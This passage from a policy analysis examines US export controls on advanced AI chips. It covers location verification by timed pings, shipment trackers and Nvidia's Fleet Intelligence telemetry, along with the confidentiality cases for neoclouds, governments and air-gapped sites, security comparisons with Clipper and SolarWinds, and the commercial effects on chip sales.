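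The fake server might pass the inspector's challenge over the internet to the real chip in China and return a genuine signature. The inspector could prevent this by disconnecting the server from outside networks, or detect it by timing the reply, which would take far longer to come from China than from a machine in the same room.

Inspectors would not have to test every server. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is fake and the inspector tests *n* servers at random, then

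chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If all the servers are fake, one test is enough. If half are fake, five tests will find one about 97% of the time. If only a tenth are fake, five tests will find one 41% of the time, and the inspector needs 22 tests to reach 90%. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because a smuggler would offer the genuine ones.

The servers in the Supermicro case were supposedly in storage, which would have made them hard to test. An inspector would have had to open sealed boxes and power the machines, perhaps in a warehouse without the necessary wiring or cooling. The inspector could instead take a few servers to a nearby data centre, though this would make the visit longer and more intrusive. BIS could make allowing such tests a condition of the export licence, so that a buyer who refused would be in breach.

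The buyer could also have cited storage as an excuse for failing a ping-based check, although with a deadline for each chip's first reply, that excuse would have become less convincing each month. Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers rarely leave them unused for long, so BIS could reasonably treat prolonged storage as a red flag.

### Trackers in the boxes

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might illegally end up in China, according to Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*. The shipments included products from Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Boston Global Forum's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Some headlines, such as BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips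 to thwart shipments to China*, were misleading because the reported trackers were separate devices hidden in the shipments, not a function of the chips.

A tracker can work while the chips are switched off and in transit, when ping-based checks reveal nothing. It can show investigators a route and a destination without relying on paperwork. But it shows only the location of the item it is placed in. In the scheme that prosecutors describe, a logistics firm took the servers out of their original packaging, so a tracker in the packaging would have stayed behind, while one hidden inside a server might have travelled on to China.

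Trackers also work only if agents already have a reason to suspect a shipment and smugglers don't find the device. Smugglers have had reason to search their shipments since August 2025. Trackers are therefore useful for gathering evidence against a suspected ring, but they are a poor way to keep account of hundreds of thousands of chips.

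## What customers would reveal, and to whom

Every check described so far gives somebody information about lawful customers as well as smugglers. A landmark server identifies the chip that replied and estimates its distance, an inspector sees inside a building, and a register links an owner's name to a serial number.

The confidentiality objection combines three claims: the information is sensitive, the checks would expose it, and they would reveal more than Nvidia and other suppliers already know. A customer has a strong complaint only if all three are true in its case. Both sides tend to argue about "data" in general, although a serial number reveals far less than a record of a chip's power use.

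### From serial numbers to workloads

The table runs from the least to the most sensitive information for a typical commercial customer.

| Information | What produces it | Who would receive it | What a competitor or foreign service could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Attestation, serial number checks | Nvidia, the landmark operator, auditors | The chip's model and rough age |
| Rough location | Timed pings, network addresses | Nvidia or another landmark operator, and BIS after an alert or in an audit | The country, and often the city |
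| Number of chips per site | A count of the chips that reply from one place, inventories, inspections | The same parties | Computing capacity, power needs, rate of growth |
| Ownership and resale | A chip register | BIS, or whoever keeps the register for it | Suppliers, buyers and business relationships |
| Telemetry | Monitoring software such as Fleet Intelligence | The site's operator and Nvidia | Busy and idle periods, faults, kind of work |
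| Facts about the work | Analysis of telemetry, or a probe on the power supply | Nvidia, or a regulator if the rules changed | Whether and when a customer is training a model |

A serial number reveals little alone, but it lets someone connect records such as an export filing, a repair request and a ping. A rough location is fairly harmless for a company that publishes the addresses of its data centres.

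A count of chips is more informative. Take the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total would be

2,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Until January 2025, a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This cluster could have performed about 7% of that number in three months. A competitor who knew the chip count could estimate the largest model the owner could train, and later counts would show how fast the owner was expanding.

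Resale records are sensitive because they reveal a distributor's list of buyers, which is one of its main assets. The distributor may want to hide that list from Nvidia in particular, because Nvidia could sell to the same buyers directly.

Customers would not all rank these disclosures the same way. A defence ministry might worry more about the number of chips at a site than about a cloud company's resale records, and disclosing even the rough location of a secret site would be serious.

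### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists about 100 items that the Fleet Intelligence software gathers from each server. Around 45 describe the machine, and the software collects them once or when they change. These include the serial number of each AI chip and the server's name, private and public network addresses, last start time, software versions and disk serial numbers. The other 55 or so are recurring measurements, such as temperature, power draw, memory use, error counts and the amount of data moving between chips.

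The list does not include customers' models, training data, prompts or source code. It has no field for a tenant's name either, but the software collects server names, and operators sometimes name servers after a customer or project.

There is also no field for geographic location. The tool estimates location from reply times, though the public network address would usually suggest a city too. Voltgrid News repeats a report that the tool's signed identity check works only on Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation. For an H100, the tool would presumably have to rely on the serial number that software on the server reports.

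The software sends its readings to a portal on Nvidia's own cloud. Nvidia says customers can view their chips there worldwide or by "compute zones", which include groups of servers at the same physical location. The portal therefore shows how many chips an enrolled customer keeps at each site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia could probably use the data to find out how smuggled chips had reached China. Nvidia could trace a lawful resale in much the same way.

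A location check needs very little of this data. The landmark needs only the identity of the chip that signed the reply, the time the reply took and an address for the next challenge. Most of the other items help an operator run its data centre, for instance by showing which memory is about to fail. Customers who chose to install the tool accepted the disclosure in return for that help. Under Nvidia's new requirement, foreign neoclouds must disclose all of the data to obtain chips, unless the company offers them a version that collects less.

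Nvidia publishes the software's source code, so customers can inspect what data leaves their machines, but they have less control over what happens to it afterwards. Nvidia says customers can use the tool for BIS audits, which suggests that they would show BIS the results themselves. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data at other times.

### What power and usage data give away

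Some of Nvidia's measurements are designed to distinguish between kinds of work. Nvidia says in its documentation that measuring activity in the chip's integer tensor circuits helps engineers tune "quantized inference", or running a finished model with less precise numbers to save time and memory. Heavy double-precision arithmetic suggests scientific computing, and a busy video encoder suggests streaming. Nvidia also says that energy readings help show which "workloads or tenants consume the most power".

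Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much an outsider could learn from more ordinary readings. They ran 162 workloads on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, and recorded nine readings once a second: processor use, memory use, the amount of memory occupied, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flow into and out of the chip. They then trained a program on labelled examples to tell whether a chip was training a model.

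The program was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. A program trained on one type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on the other types, so a snooper would not need labelled examples from the victim's own hardware.

All nine readings are on Nvidia's list, but the list doesn't give a sampling rate. The result may not hold if Fleet Intelligence takes readings much less often than once a second. Even one reading a minute would probably show when a weeks-long training run started, paused and finished.

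Training is easy to recognise because it repeats the same cycle. The model makes predictions (the forward pass), works out how to correct its errors (the backward pass) and then applies the corrections. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how these differences affect a data centre's power draw. The draw fluctuates in a regular rhythm during training and in a slower one during further training of an existing model. During inference, the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies, with no steady rhythm. If the modelling is realistic, an electricity supplier with a fast enough meter could already detect some training runs without any data from the chips.

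A sensor outside the chip can also reveal what kind of work a customer is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of AI and other work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. They tested only one chip, and because the method requires physical access, the risk comes more from a visitor or a landlord than from a remote landmark.

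Gargiulo and Kulp also cite more alarming research. Some teams have recovered the structure and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of neural networks from physical signals given off by the hardware. Others have reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model processed each piece of it. Fleet Intelligence's listed fields include neither kind of data, and none of this research suggests that slow readings of power and temperature could reveal weights or text.

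The information that telemetry could realistically leak is therefore the schedule and scale of a customer's work. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never accesses models or training data. But a start-up might still consider its privacy breached if a rival learned that it had begun a training run on 2,000 chips in June, restarted it twice and finished in September.

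### Single pings and whole fleets

Supporters of location checks say the checks would reveal little about customers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a timed check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip" and would not show the chip's exact position. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the software would run separately from the customer's work.

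They are right that an individual ping doesn't reveal the models or data in the chip's memory, because neither the landmark's random number nor the chip's signature depends on them.

The CAIS Action Fund adds that operators already monitor each chip's power use, and that power patterns "could reveal AI training schedules". It argues that customers who accept this monitoring for commercial reasons can accept a much less revealing check for national security. This argument applies well to companies that already send their telemetry to Nvidia, but less well to those that keep it in-house, or that bought their chips from a reseller and have no dealings with Nvidia.

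A single ping also doesn't reveal fleet size, but a landmark operator who checks every chip can count them. Each signature matches one certificate, so if chips with 2,400 different certificates reply from the same network address in Johor, the operator learns roughly how big that data centre is. If 3,000 reply three months later, the operator learns how fast it is growing. Burga's statement covers only the contents of one reply, not what someone could learn by combining all of them.

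The danger grows if the replies go into a central register alongside owners' names and addresses. Hoefer, the Washington strategist who doubted that location checks would work, also warned that tracking could do more to "broadcast sensitive locations" than to protect them. He was thinking partly of beacons and GPS receivers, which the bill does not require, but his warning also applies well to a register. A foreign intelligence service could use the register to choose data centres to attack, and smugglers could use it to find small owners who might sell.

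A register kept by the Commerce Department could still be hacked. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary.

According to the CAIS Action Fund, companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. However, the June text of the Chip Security Act would also allow Commerce to keep its own register. Customers would not know which arrangement applied until the regulations were issued.

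Customers might also wonder whether chip tracking would later be used for other purposes. In their IAPS paper, Brass and Aarne suggested that regulators might later lock or slow chips in restricted places, once chips had suitable mechanisms. Representative Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, objected that an earlier version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", wording the sponsors have since removed.

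Some researchers do want regulators to know what chips are doing, mainly to enforce possible future limits on AI training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a register and location checks are not enough for this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares an operator's declared work with the current its chip draws.

Such an expansion isn't inevitable, but some mechanisms would make it much easier than others. Software that only answers pings collects no usage data, so to share any, someone would have to write and install new software. Fleet Intelligence already collects the data, so a change of policy alone could add a recipient.

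### A neocloud with confidential tenants

Suppose a neocloud in Johor rents 4,000 chips to a few tenants. One is an AI start-up whose contract forbids the neocloud from disclosing how the start-up uses its chips.

The confidentiality objection to a check on location alone is weak for a neocloud, because the location and size of its data centre are not very sensitive. Neoclouds often advertise both to attract customers, and Nvidia probably knows how many chips it supplied. Nvidia would therefore learn little from the pings, and would not learn which tenant was using which chip.

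Fleet Intelligence would reveal more. If the start-up trained a model on half the chips, those 2,000 chips would become busy at about the same time and show similar patterns of use for weeks. No dedicated field would give Nvidia the start-up's name, but Nvidia might learn it from a server name or a press release about the rental deal. The start-up has a reason to care who can see the portal, because Nvidia develops its own AI models and sells chips to the start-up's competitors. The start-up accepted in its contract that the neocloud's staff can see the telemetry, but it may never have agreed to let Nvidia see it.

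For this customer, all three claims in the objection are right about Nvidia's full telemetry but mostly wrong about pings. Nvidia could remove much of the problem by letting a neocloud meet the requirement with only identity and location data.

### A foreign government's data centre

Suppose a Thai ministry runs 1,000 chips for tax and health records. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand, so BIS would learn the buyer and the destination before the sale. BIS would learn almost nothing new from the first location report.

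Continuing checks could also show whether the ministry had moved its chips, bought others from a reseller, or shut down part of the site. Those facts might matter during a trade dispute or a security crisis, even though the checks would not have accessed any tax records.

The ministry's main difficulty is who would receive the information. A company may be satisfied if the US government promises to keep its information from competitors, but a foreign ministry would be disclosing its information to another country's government. A portal run by Nvidia does not fully solve this, because US authorities can legally demand records from an American company. Thailand might also have laws that restrict sending such data abroad, a conflict that the bill requires Commerce to address.

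Flynn writes that allies are increasingly worried about the security and privacy of American technology, but calls those worries "unfounded". His article is evidence that these governments may distrust a tracking requirement, but much weaker evidence that the requirement would expose their secrets. A ping would expose a little about the ministry, and the exposure would be considerably larger if a register in Washington recorded every government site in the ministry's country.

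### An air-gapped defence site

The hardest case is an allied defence ministry that keeps 500 chips on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside. The site's location, the number of chips and the times when they are busy may all be secret.

A ping could reveal the first two if it reached the chips, but it cannot reach them. The site would have to rely on audits and declarations, the bill's other methods. Commerce could presumably accept a declaration from the allied government itself.

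These options make compliance possible, but an audit is more intrusive than the ping it replaces, because an inspector would learn the exact address, see the racks and meet the staff. For this customer, the confidentiality objection is therefore strongest against the audit, the low-tech alternative. A declaration reveals the least but also gives BIS the least proof.

Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode, which Nvidia says writes its data to local files. A customer could remove sensitive items and send the rest out on a disk. But a file cannot prove where the chips are, because nobody outside the site has timed their responses. Even a signed file would show only which chips produced it, and those chips could have been in Shenzhen.

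A portable landmark might offer a compromise. An official whom both governments trusted could carry a small sealed computer into the building, connect it to the internal network and time the chips' replies. Since the official would know where the computer was, a quick reply would show that the chips were close by. The official could then leave the computer behind or wipe it, and take out only a statement that a given number of chips had passed. This would still require a visit, but the visitor would not need to see the servers or copy their records. The ministry would have to examine the computer carefully before allowing it to connect to a secret network.

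### Who should hold the records

CSET proposes that an independent third party run the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports. This would help with confidentiality, because Nvidia would supply the certificates needed to check signatures without having to see where each customer's reply came from. BIS could receive an alert when a chip failed a check and nothing when it passed.

The third party would then know where the world's exported AI chips are, which would make it a target too. Dividing the records could limit the damage from a breach. The landmark operator could hold certificates and reply times but not owners' names, while a separate register held names and declared sites but no reply times. The two would compare entries only when a chip failed. A thief would have to break into both to get all the information, though network addresses in the landmark operator's records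 would still reveal some owners.

The operator's nationality is a harder problem. An American operator would be subject to American legal demands, so the Thai ministry might prefer a Thai one, but BIS might not trust a Thai operator to report a Thai customer. Two landmarks in the same city, one run by each side, would let each government check the other's result, but both operators would learn roughly where the chips were.

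US law already gives some protection to business information that BIS holds. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the agency must generally withhold from the public what companies submit in licence applications, in required reports and during enforcement, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

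These laws should stop a competitor from getting a neocloud's chip count through a public records request. They do little to stop hackers, and they do not prevent the US government from using the information. They govern only what officials do with the records, so a customer whose data is stored on Nvidia's portal has to rely on its contract with Nvidia and on ordinary privacy and trade secret law.

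### Proving compliance while disclosing less

The surest protection is not to collect the data. A ping can only show that a chip is within some distance of a landmark, so an owner can hide the chip's position by delaying its reply. If the landmark is in Singapore, any reply within about 13 milliseconds rules out China. If every lawful chip in the region replied at 12 milliseconds, the replies would show only that each chip was within 1,800 km of the landmark.

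Owners could also send their replies through a shared relay to hide the data centre's network address. This would be harmless as long as the total delay stayed below the limit. The verifier would have to agree to the relay beforehand, since unexplained delay looks suspicious. The method would not work near a border such as Vietnam's with China, where the limit is under a millisecond.

A register could disclose less too. Each owner would write an entry for every chip, with its serial number, site and date, and add a long random number. The owner would then run each entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse, and give BIS only the codes. Later, an auditor would choose some serial numbers at random. The owner would reveal those entries and their random numbers, and the auditor would recompute the codes to check that the owner had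 not changed the entries.

The random number is essential because it makes guessing the serial number infeasible. The example serial number in Nvidia's documentation has 13 digits, which allows ten trillion possibilities. Without the random number, a good graphics card could try them all in less than an hour.

If an owner had 10,000 chips and had secretly moved 3% of them, a random check of 100 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The owner would disclose the locations of only 1% of its chips. The auditor would still have to verify those 100 locations by a ping or a visit, because a hash proves only that the owner has not changed its original claim about where the chips are.

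Cryptographers have also developed signatures that prove a device belongs to an approved group without identifying it, and the security chips in ordinary computers can use them. An AI chip could in principle prove that it was a genuine exported chip near Singapore without revealing its serial number. But BIS needs to know which chip has failed to reply. One compromise might be for each chip to produce one anonymous token a month. If a region had received 50,000 chips and only 47,000 tokens arrived, BIS could ask owners there to identify their chips. This would hide the size of each owner's fleet most of the time, but it would require new firmware, and BIS would respond more slowly to a single missing server.

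How much BIS could rely on such designs depends on what it wants to know. If it only wants to know whether a chip is outside China, a yes or no is enough, and a neocloud could move servers from Johor to Jakarta without telling anyone. But if it wants to hold every reseller to a declared address, as CSET's proposal to track each chip's intended location implies, it will need much of the information that customers want to keep confidential.

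## Whether tracking functions weaken chips and trust in them

The claims that tracking would make American chips less secure and that foreigners would stop buying them need different evidence, though critics of location checks often treat one as following from the other. Engineers can test the first by inspecting the code, keys and network connections that a check adds for vulnerabilities. Foreign sales depend on what buyers believe and what else is for sale. Buyers might refuse a secure chip because Congress had ordered the tracking, or accept a flawed one because nothing else is as fast.

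### Two warnings about backdoors

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which appeared on 5 August 2025, five days after China's cyber regulator questioned the company about its chips. His NVIDIA author page, *David Reber Jr*, lists more than ten years of technology and security work for the US government.

Reber argues that a kill switch, a built-in control that can disable a chip from outside, is a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers, so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system. A kill switch removes that protection, because anyone who learns to operate it can stop every chip that has one, including those in hospital scanners and air traffic radar. He adds that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them.

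This is a good argument against kill switches, but Reber does not discuss location checks. He also rejects the comparison with "find my phone", because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence fitted that description until Nvidia decided to make it compulsory for foreign neoclouds, though it is still software and the neoclouds will still know it is there.

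Nvidia published the statement to discourage Congress from regulating its products and to reassure Beijing while the company was trying to restart sales in China.

Luke O'Grady criticised the Chip Security Act more directly, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group that also publishes filings by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry association. The Center has long opposed encryption backdoors, so it had its own reasons to object to the bill. O'Grady warns that hackers who found a flaw in the required mechanism could locate chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, and might also disrupt the chips or shut them down. Older chips could keep the flaw for years, adding to the work of security teams that already struggle with products near the end of their lives.

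O'Grady was writing about the 2025 bill. His warning about shutdowns relied partly on its clause about modifying smuggled chips, which the sponsors have since removed. His other two points still apply. He also expected chips to need extra components and more power, but the working H100 prototype needed no new hardware, and signing a few short messages takes a negligible share of a chip's time.

### What the Clipper chip did

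Reber and O'Grady both compare these proposals to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed in 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls and data strongly enough to stop ordinary eavesdroppers, but left the government a way to decrypt them.

For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key, which the chip used to encrypt the conversation. The chip also sent a short block of data, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, that contained the temporary key encrypted with a permanent key unique to that chip. Two government agencies each held half of every permanent key. With legal authorisation, investigators could combine the halves, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving out the access field, the receiving chip decrypted a call only if the field passed a checksum, a short code that confirms a message is well formed.

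In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short. Because it had only 65,536 possible values, a user could feed randomly generated access fields to a chip until one passed. This took about 65,000 attempts on average, or less than an hour on Blaze's equipment. The user could then send the fake field with a call. The phone at the other end would work normally, but investigators would find no usable key.

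The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", which is nearly the reverse of what Blaze found. His attack let users keep the NSA's strong encryption while shutting the government out. It did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. A smuggler might similarly keep a chip's computing power while blocking its location replies. The 1994 flaw is therefore better evidence that people will evade location checks than that the checks will let hackers in.

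Clipper's store of keys is more relevant to security. A thief who obtained both halves of a chip's permanent key could have decrypted its calls, including any past calls the thief had recorded. NVIDIA is right to call this a centralised vulnerability. In a location check, the landmark server holds only public certificates and the device key stays inside the chip, so no similar store is needed. Someone who broke into the landmark server could steal or falsify location records, but would not find a key to the customer's data.

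The Clipper comparison holds better for how buyers might react. Clipper served the government, but it was built into products that customers had to want. Only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center, and support in Congress and the Clinton administration disappeared. Customers in the 1990s, however, could get encryption without a government key. The Act would apply to every company that exports the listed chips from the United States, so a buyer who objected to Nvidia's tracking could not avoid the requirement by choosing AMD.

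### What a location check would add

Supporters reply that the main parts, the device key and attestation, are already in the chips. Transformer points out that a timed check doesn't require a kill switch or a backdoor. The magazine discloses that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which employs James Petrie, one of the experts it cites. According to The Decoder, software experts also told Reuters that a company could verify a chip's location without compromising its security.

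A timed ping does not let the landmark read the chip's memory or give it commands, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. But it would add some code and connections, any of which could have flaws.

| Part | Does it exist already? | What a location check adds | What a flaw might allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and attestation | Yes, in the H100 and Blackwell | Regular signing of challenges from landmarks | Tricking the chip into signing a misleading message |
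| Firmware updates | Yes | Perhaps an update to make replies faster | Little that a malicious update could not do already |
| Program on the server that handles the pings | Only where operators run a tool such as Fleet Intelligence | A program and an outside connection wherever the check is compulsory | Breaking into the server |
| List of trusted landmarks | Only in existing location tools | A list that someone must keep up to date | Sending the chip to a false landmark |
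| Location records | Only in existing location tools | Records for many more chips | Learning or altering chips' locations |

Engineers can prevent the problem in the first row fairly easily. The chip signs attestation reports and location replies with the same secret key, so an attacker posing as a landmark might send a "random number" that was really part of some other message and get the chip to sign it. The usual defence is to have the chip add a fixed label to everything it signs for a location check, so that the signature can't be used for any other purpose.

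The program on the server is a bigger concern because it communicates with outside machines. If it also had broad permissions, a hacker who took control of it might reach the customer's models and data. This has happened with other monitoring software. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds Orion, a network monitoring tool, and that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. SolarWinds is a closer precedent than Clipper because the customers had installed a legitimate tool and the attackers got in through its maker.

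A location program could be much smaller than Orion, and its designers could limit the damage from a flaw. They could deny it access to customers' files and have the server open the connection to the landmark, so that outsiders could not contact the program uninvited. The landmark could still send its timed challenge once the connection was open. Fleet Intelligence's source code is open to outside inspection, which is an advantage, but the program collects about a hundred kinds of data and so has more to protect.

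Existing update systems carry their own risks, so they do not fully answer the security objection either. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software, and criminals then used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. The certificates were for Windows programs, not AI chip firmware, but the theft shows why buyers might worry about any system that lets a manufacturer change their machines. Buyers already accept that risk when they install Nvidia's drivers, and a location check would add only a little to it.

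Location checks would also give smugglers a reason to extract device keys. Few people have much to gain from doing so now. If a copied key could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, smuggling rings might pay for research into copying keys. The same technique could then hurt cloud customers who rely on attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine before they send it confidential data. Nvidia would have to protect the keys better for everyone.

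Nvidia and the Center are right that a location check adds risk, but they make their case mostly by describing something more dangerous. A flaw in a check that only reports would most likely expose location records or the server running the program. It could not trigger a kill switch, because such a check has none. Independent testing could show how large the remaining risk is. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends a review led by the US standards agency NIST before any mandate. That seems sensible for the program on the server, which is the newest part and the easiest to get wrong.

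### China summons Nvidia over the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for Chinese customers. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more, according to Tang (2025) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

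The regulator offered very little evidence. It noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It did not name the experts, describe a flaw or publish a test of the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) takes the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill at the time.

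Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was also sceptical because the announcement had so little detail. A reader quotes his remarks in a comment on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), a short post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Another reader asks how a remote shutdown would work when an AI chip sits inside a computer and does not handle its own network traffic. A Chinese operator could block commands from outside, which makes a remote shutdown harder, but only a detailed examination of the chip could rule out a hidden function.

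The summons was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible sum for Nvidia. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. China opened one into the American memory chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company 51 days later. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

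The accusation also fitted China's existing policy. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested Chinese chips and operating systems for sensitive posts. A tracking proposal in Congress gave officials a convenient argument for this advice, even though no law yet required tracking in chips.

### What happened to sales in China

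H20 sales did not recover as Nvidia had hoped. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said they were about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025. She said the large orders had not come because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

The more powerful H200 followed a similar course after Washington loosened its controls in January 2026. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an American official said deliveries had begun by mid-July but were very limited. Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

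According to that Reuters report, Beijing limited H200 imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese companies evidently wanted more of the chips than their government would let in.

The procurement records C4ADS studied also suggest that fear of backdoors was not the main obstacle, because Chinese universities and research institutions kept buying restricted Nvidia chips after the summons. Such buyers would have good reason to avoid a chip that Washington could track or turn off, but they may have planned to keep the chips offline or may not have believed the accusation.

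The H20 affair is evidence that a rival government can use a tracking proposal against American companies. CSIS treats it as an early example of the commercial backlash that embedded security features can cause, but it is weaker evidence of that. Nvidia said the H20 had no tracking function and Beijing summoned the company anyway, so leaving the function out could not have prevented the accusation. Nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost because of it, since US licensing, Chinese industrial policy and competition from Chinese chips were all reducing sales at the same time.

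### Buyers in other countries

Countries without China's industrial policy would be a better test of the commercial claim, but there is almost no evidence from them yet. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds was nine days old on 9 December 2026, and no neocloud had publicly cancelled an order over it.

One of the few reactions on record comes from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that under the new US licence rules for Malaysia and four other countries, honest customers who had already passed screening faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He was not complaining about Fleet Intelligence, and said his company would install the tool if it helped customers get approval.

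Nvidia's latest results, which predate the requirement, show data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. The Hopper sales to China were about 2% of that. Combined spending by foreign and American customers grew this much even though Congress advanced the tracking bill and Nvidia released a tool that can locate chips during the same year. Nvidia could still have lost some buyers without it showing in the total, because when chips are scarce, another customer will buy whatever a wary one turns down.

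CSIS cites fighter jet sales as a sign of how foreign buyers might react to tracking functions. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or abandoned purchases of the American F-35, partly over concerns about US control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part, so the case does not show how much the software mattered. Governments also expect to rely on fighter jets in a war, possibly against American wishes, which few neoclouds consider when buying servers.

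Buyers who distrust American chips also need an alternative. CSIS thinks chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from this distrust, but does not name a chip that could replace Nvidia's. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, remained far behind in quality and scale. The commercial risk is therefore probably small in the near term and larger over a decade, because distrust could persuade governments to fund competitors that do not exist yet.

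Sales in 2027 might show more clearly whether the new tracking requirement reduces demand, if analysts separate its effect from that of the new licence rules. A neocloud in Japan will have to use Fleet Intelligence, but Japan is not one of the five countries that the November rule singled out. An ordinary company in Malaysia needs a licence but does not have to use the tool. If orders fell among Japanese neoclouds but held up among Malaysian companies, tracking would be the more likely cause, while the opposite pattern would suggest that the licences were responsible.

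Nvidia's conduct suggests that it thinks the commercial damage is bearable. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Fleet Intelligence would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and argued that the world's AI should run on American technology. He evidently sees the two aims as compatible. But Nvidia made the tool compulsory during a smuggling scandal, when refusing might have led Congress to impose something worse, so its decision shows only that it preferred tracking to the likely alternatives.

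### Whether verification could open markets

A location check might also increase sales if it led the US government to approve exports that it would otherwise refuse. CSIS has doubts about a mandate but recommends giving buyers who agree to verification easier access to American chips. Rudometkin conditionally welcomed Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that some sellers would accept such an arrangement.

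Suppose a neocloud in Johor applies for 4,000 chips and BIS has no evidence against it, but knows that similar companies have vanished with their stock. Without later checks, BIS must decide based on the company's paperwork alone. With weekly pings, it would learn soon after installation if the chips stopped responding, and could block the next delivery. An exporter might offer to ship 500 at a time, with each batch depending on good reports from the last. The neocloud would then risk its future supply if it diverted the first batch, and BIS would take less risk by approving the application.

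Location verification helps only with license applications that BIS would refuse mainly because it feared the chips would be moved. If BIS would have approved the sale anyway, the check only adds a burden. If BIS objects to the customer, or to who might rent the chips over a network, knowing where the chips are will not change its decision. Verification would not have helped with the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong either, because the Chinese government was blocking them.

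Whether sellers gain overall depends on how many orders fall into each group. If BIS refused a fifth of foreign orders by value, and the checks led it to approve a quarter of those, sales would rise by 5% of the value of all foreign orders. Sellers would lose that gain if the checks also drove away about one in sixteen of the buyers whose orders BIS already approved. These figures are illustrative because neither BIS nor Nvidia has published the real ones.

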